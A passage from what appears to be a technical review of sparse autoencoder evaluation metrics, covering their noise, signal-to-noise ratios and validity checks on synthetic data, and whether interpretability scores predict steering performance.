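Widening the dictionary looks like another case of the surrogate paradox, since fidelity rises while separation falls. This evidence is only as reliable as the separation scores, and a later audit found serious problems with two of them.

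### How noisy the scores are

Chanin examined six of the scores, counting the two versions of sparse probing separately. The simplest test was to score the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five results, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
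|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, original tasks, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, two SAEs would have to differ by more than the whole average score before a single comparison meant anything.

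RAVEL is the average of two scores that each vary much more between runs than the average does. The score for changing the intended fact had a standard deviation of 0.019, and the score for leaving other facts alone had one of 0.018. Since the average hardly changes, runs that changed the intended fact more often must also have disturbed other facts more. A team that cares about side effects needs both scores, and each is about as noisy as SCR or worse.

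RAVEL's standard prompts also suit only some models, because the SAEBench version uses prompts chosen for Gemma-2-2B. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran this version on SAEs for Qwen-2.5-3B, and all the scores were close to 0.50, roughly what an intervention that does nothing would get.

A score can be repeatable on one SAE and still fail to distinguish it from others. To test how well scores distinguish SAEs, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, saved each at 28 points during training, and scored every saved version. The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between the four SAEs' average scores divided by the typical fluctuation in one SAE's score during training, after removing the overall trend. At a ratio of 1, the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations.

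| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| MSE | 14.2 |
| Preservation of the model's prediction loss | 8.4 |
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks | 5.4–6.6 |
| SCR, up to 20 latents removed | 3.5–3.9 |
| Sparse probing, original tasks | 2.8–4.2 |
| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 1.1–1.6 |

These four SAEs were deliberately different, but among four similar Matryoshka variants, only about 16% of the variation in automated interpretability scores came from differences between the variants. The rest came from the random starting point and the stage of training. This noise also makes a surrogate harder to validate. If the score's reliability is roughly 0.16, a true R² of 0.6 with a perfectly measured safety outcome would appear as 0.16 × 0.6, or about 0.1. A weak correlation between one of these scores and a task result may therefore reflect noise in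 the score more than the property it measures.

### Reliability and validity

MSE is the most reliable of these scores, meaning that repeated measurements give nearly the same ranking. Reliability does not establish validity, which is whether the ranking reflects what the user cares about.

The four Matryoshka variants, which used from one to four nested dictionaries in each training step, illustrate how two metrics can each give repeatable results but rank different SAEs first. By MSE, the ranking of the four was identical for all three random starting points, with the one-dictionary variant best. This is unsurprising, because each extra nested dictionary gives training another goal besides full reconstruction. By sparse probing on the 113 tasks with k = 5, the two-dictionary variant was best every time. The probing result is less secure, since three winners picked at random from four variants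 would agree 1 time in 16.

#### Known features

Chanin tested validity with 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations, where the true features are known. The next table shows rank correlations with direction match, the average cosine similarity between latents and their paired true features.

| Score | With few latents | With many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features | 0.70 (k = 1) | 0.49 (k = 16) |
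| SCR | 0.65 (10 removed) | −0.64 (500 removed) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 removed) | 0.60 (500 removed) |

Sparse probing did best overall. Its correlation was 0.87 when k was 16 and the concept combined two or three features, as many human concepts probably do. But its accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, so it could barely distinguish SAEs whose direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It also reveals little about whether latents are active at the right times, because the probe sets its own threshold and can ignore weak activity on irrelevant inputs.

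SCR scores depend heavily on N, the number of latents removed. At N = 500, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score worse. Even at N = 10, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin changed the statistics of the synthetic data, the correlation between SCR score and feature recovery at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

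This test can't cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, because synthetic activations come with no text to describe and no language model to edit. In a summary for practitioners, Chanin rates the validity of the fidelity scores as "high", but the study gives no correlation for them. The rating also seems to be in some tension with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's statement that the synthetic benchmark reproduces the disconnect between reconstruction and the quality of latents.

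#### Shuffled directions

Another of Chanin's checks favours fidelity. It takes a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffles the decoder, so that each latent keeps its activity but gets another latent's direction. The scores changed as follows:

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, original tasks | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
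| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' activity, so they can't detect the damage to the directions. Steering uses the directions, so this SAE would be useless for it despite its good scores. MSE would reveal the damage because the reconstructions would be nonsense. A developer who replaced MSE with sparse probing would miss the damage.

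#### Trained and random models

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs for a trained Pythia-1B model with SAEs for the same model with random weights. Sparse probing and SCR scores were clearly higher for the trained model, as they should be. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for it. TPP was higher for the random model, but the underlying probes are much less accurate on that model, so Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models.

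#### Scores that fall during training

SCR and TPP can also fall as an SAE trains. When the test removed 10 latents, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens for Chanin's two BatchTopK SAEs. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. Chanin considers this a flaw in the scores, reasoning that more training must make an SAE better.

That assumption favours MSE, which passes because training minimises it. A test of the surrogate has to establish whether training for fidelity makes a tool more useful, and some NLAs became less useful with further training. A falling SCR could mean that the SAE is getting worse at separating concepts. When many latents are removed, the synthetic results support Chanin, because SCR also fell as feature recovery improved. When 10 are removed, the evidence conflicts, and either reading could be right.

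Chanin advises researchers to avoid SCR and TPP. Without them, the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, and the audit didn't examine absorption. Matryoshka SAEs probably do separate concepts better, but the size of their advantage is less certain. The claim that wider dictionaries separate concepts worse is weakened more, because only the absorption results still support it.

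### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang and colleagues tested whether automated interpretability scores could substitute for steering scores. This would save a lot of time, since on their hardware scoring one SAE's interpretability took about 10 minutes, while scoring its steering took 15 to 23 hours.

They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they took 100 latents with automatic descriptions, steered with each latent, and scored the results with AxBench's ratings. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is

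τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The result was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sparsity could produce some of this association, because L0 affects both scores. The next table compares only SAEs with similar L0.

| L0 | τ | 95% confidence interval |
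|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

The average is 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Interpretability may still be a fair guide among the sparsest SAEs, but each row has only 15 SAEs and mixes three language models.

The confidence intervals for these groups are unreliable in the first version of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), released before the final conference version. They run from about −0.37 to 0.37 in every row, the range expected if interpretability and steering were unrelated. At an L0 of 50, the estimate of 0.54 lies outside the interval given for it.

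Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output were obscuring the relationship. They therefore strengthened each latent while the model read a neutral prompt, and measured how much the probability of the most likely next token changed. Steering only with latents that caused large changes at least doubled the average score on all three models. It also beat selection by the output score of Arad and colleagues, by between 13% and 41%. (The paper's headline figure of 52.5% is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection.)

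After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs steer best once the user picks strong latents. That is plausible, but noise may explain part of the fall. For each SAE, they tried several sets of latents, some with only one or a few members, and kept the set that steered best. A score from so few latents is much less stable than an average over 100, and this would weaken any correlation. The intervals before and after selection also overlap slightly.

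Interpretability was no better for choosing latents within an SAE. Steering with only the most interpretable 10% of latents changed the average score by −35% on Gemma-2-2B, +10% on Qwen-2.5-3B and −19% on Gemma-2-9B.

The concepts in this study included gravitational lensing and the word "based", so even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that interpretability predicts a safety outcome.

### The metrics compared

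The table below compares the fidelity scores with other metrics. A safety outcome here is a result such as resisting jailbreaks, detecting deception or finding a hidden objective. A developer who uses sparse probing or RAVEL alongside MSE learns something about how an SAE represents concepts, but has no evidence yet that a better score means better safety outcomes.

| Metric | Is it repeatable? | Does it track known features? | Has it predicted a safety outcome? |
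|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Yes, the steadiest | Mixed results on synthetic data | No consistent link in a test of jailbreak resistance with 13 SAEs |
| Loss recovered | Yes, but less steady than MSE | Untested | Untested; a related score, output KL, predicted steering of sentiment and truthfulness |
| Automated interpretability | Yes on one SAE, but poor at telling SAEs apart | Untested | Untested; weak link with ordinary steering |
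| Sparse probing | Yes with 113 tasks, less so with the original 35 | Yes for directions, poorly for when latents are active | Untested |
| RAVEL | Yes for the average, less so for its two parts | Untested | Untested |
| SCR | Moderately | Only when the test removes few latents, and not on all synthetic data | Untested |
| TPP | No with 10 latents removed | No with 10 latents removed | Untested |
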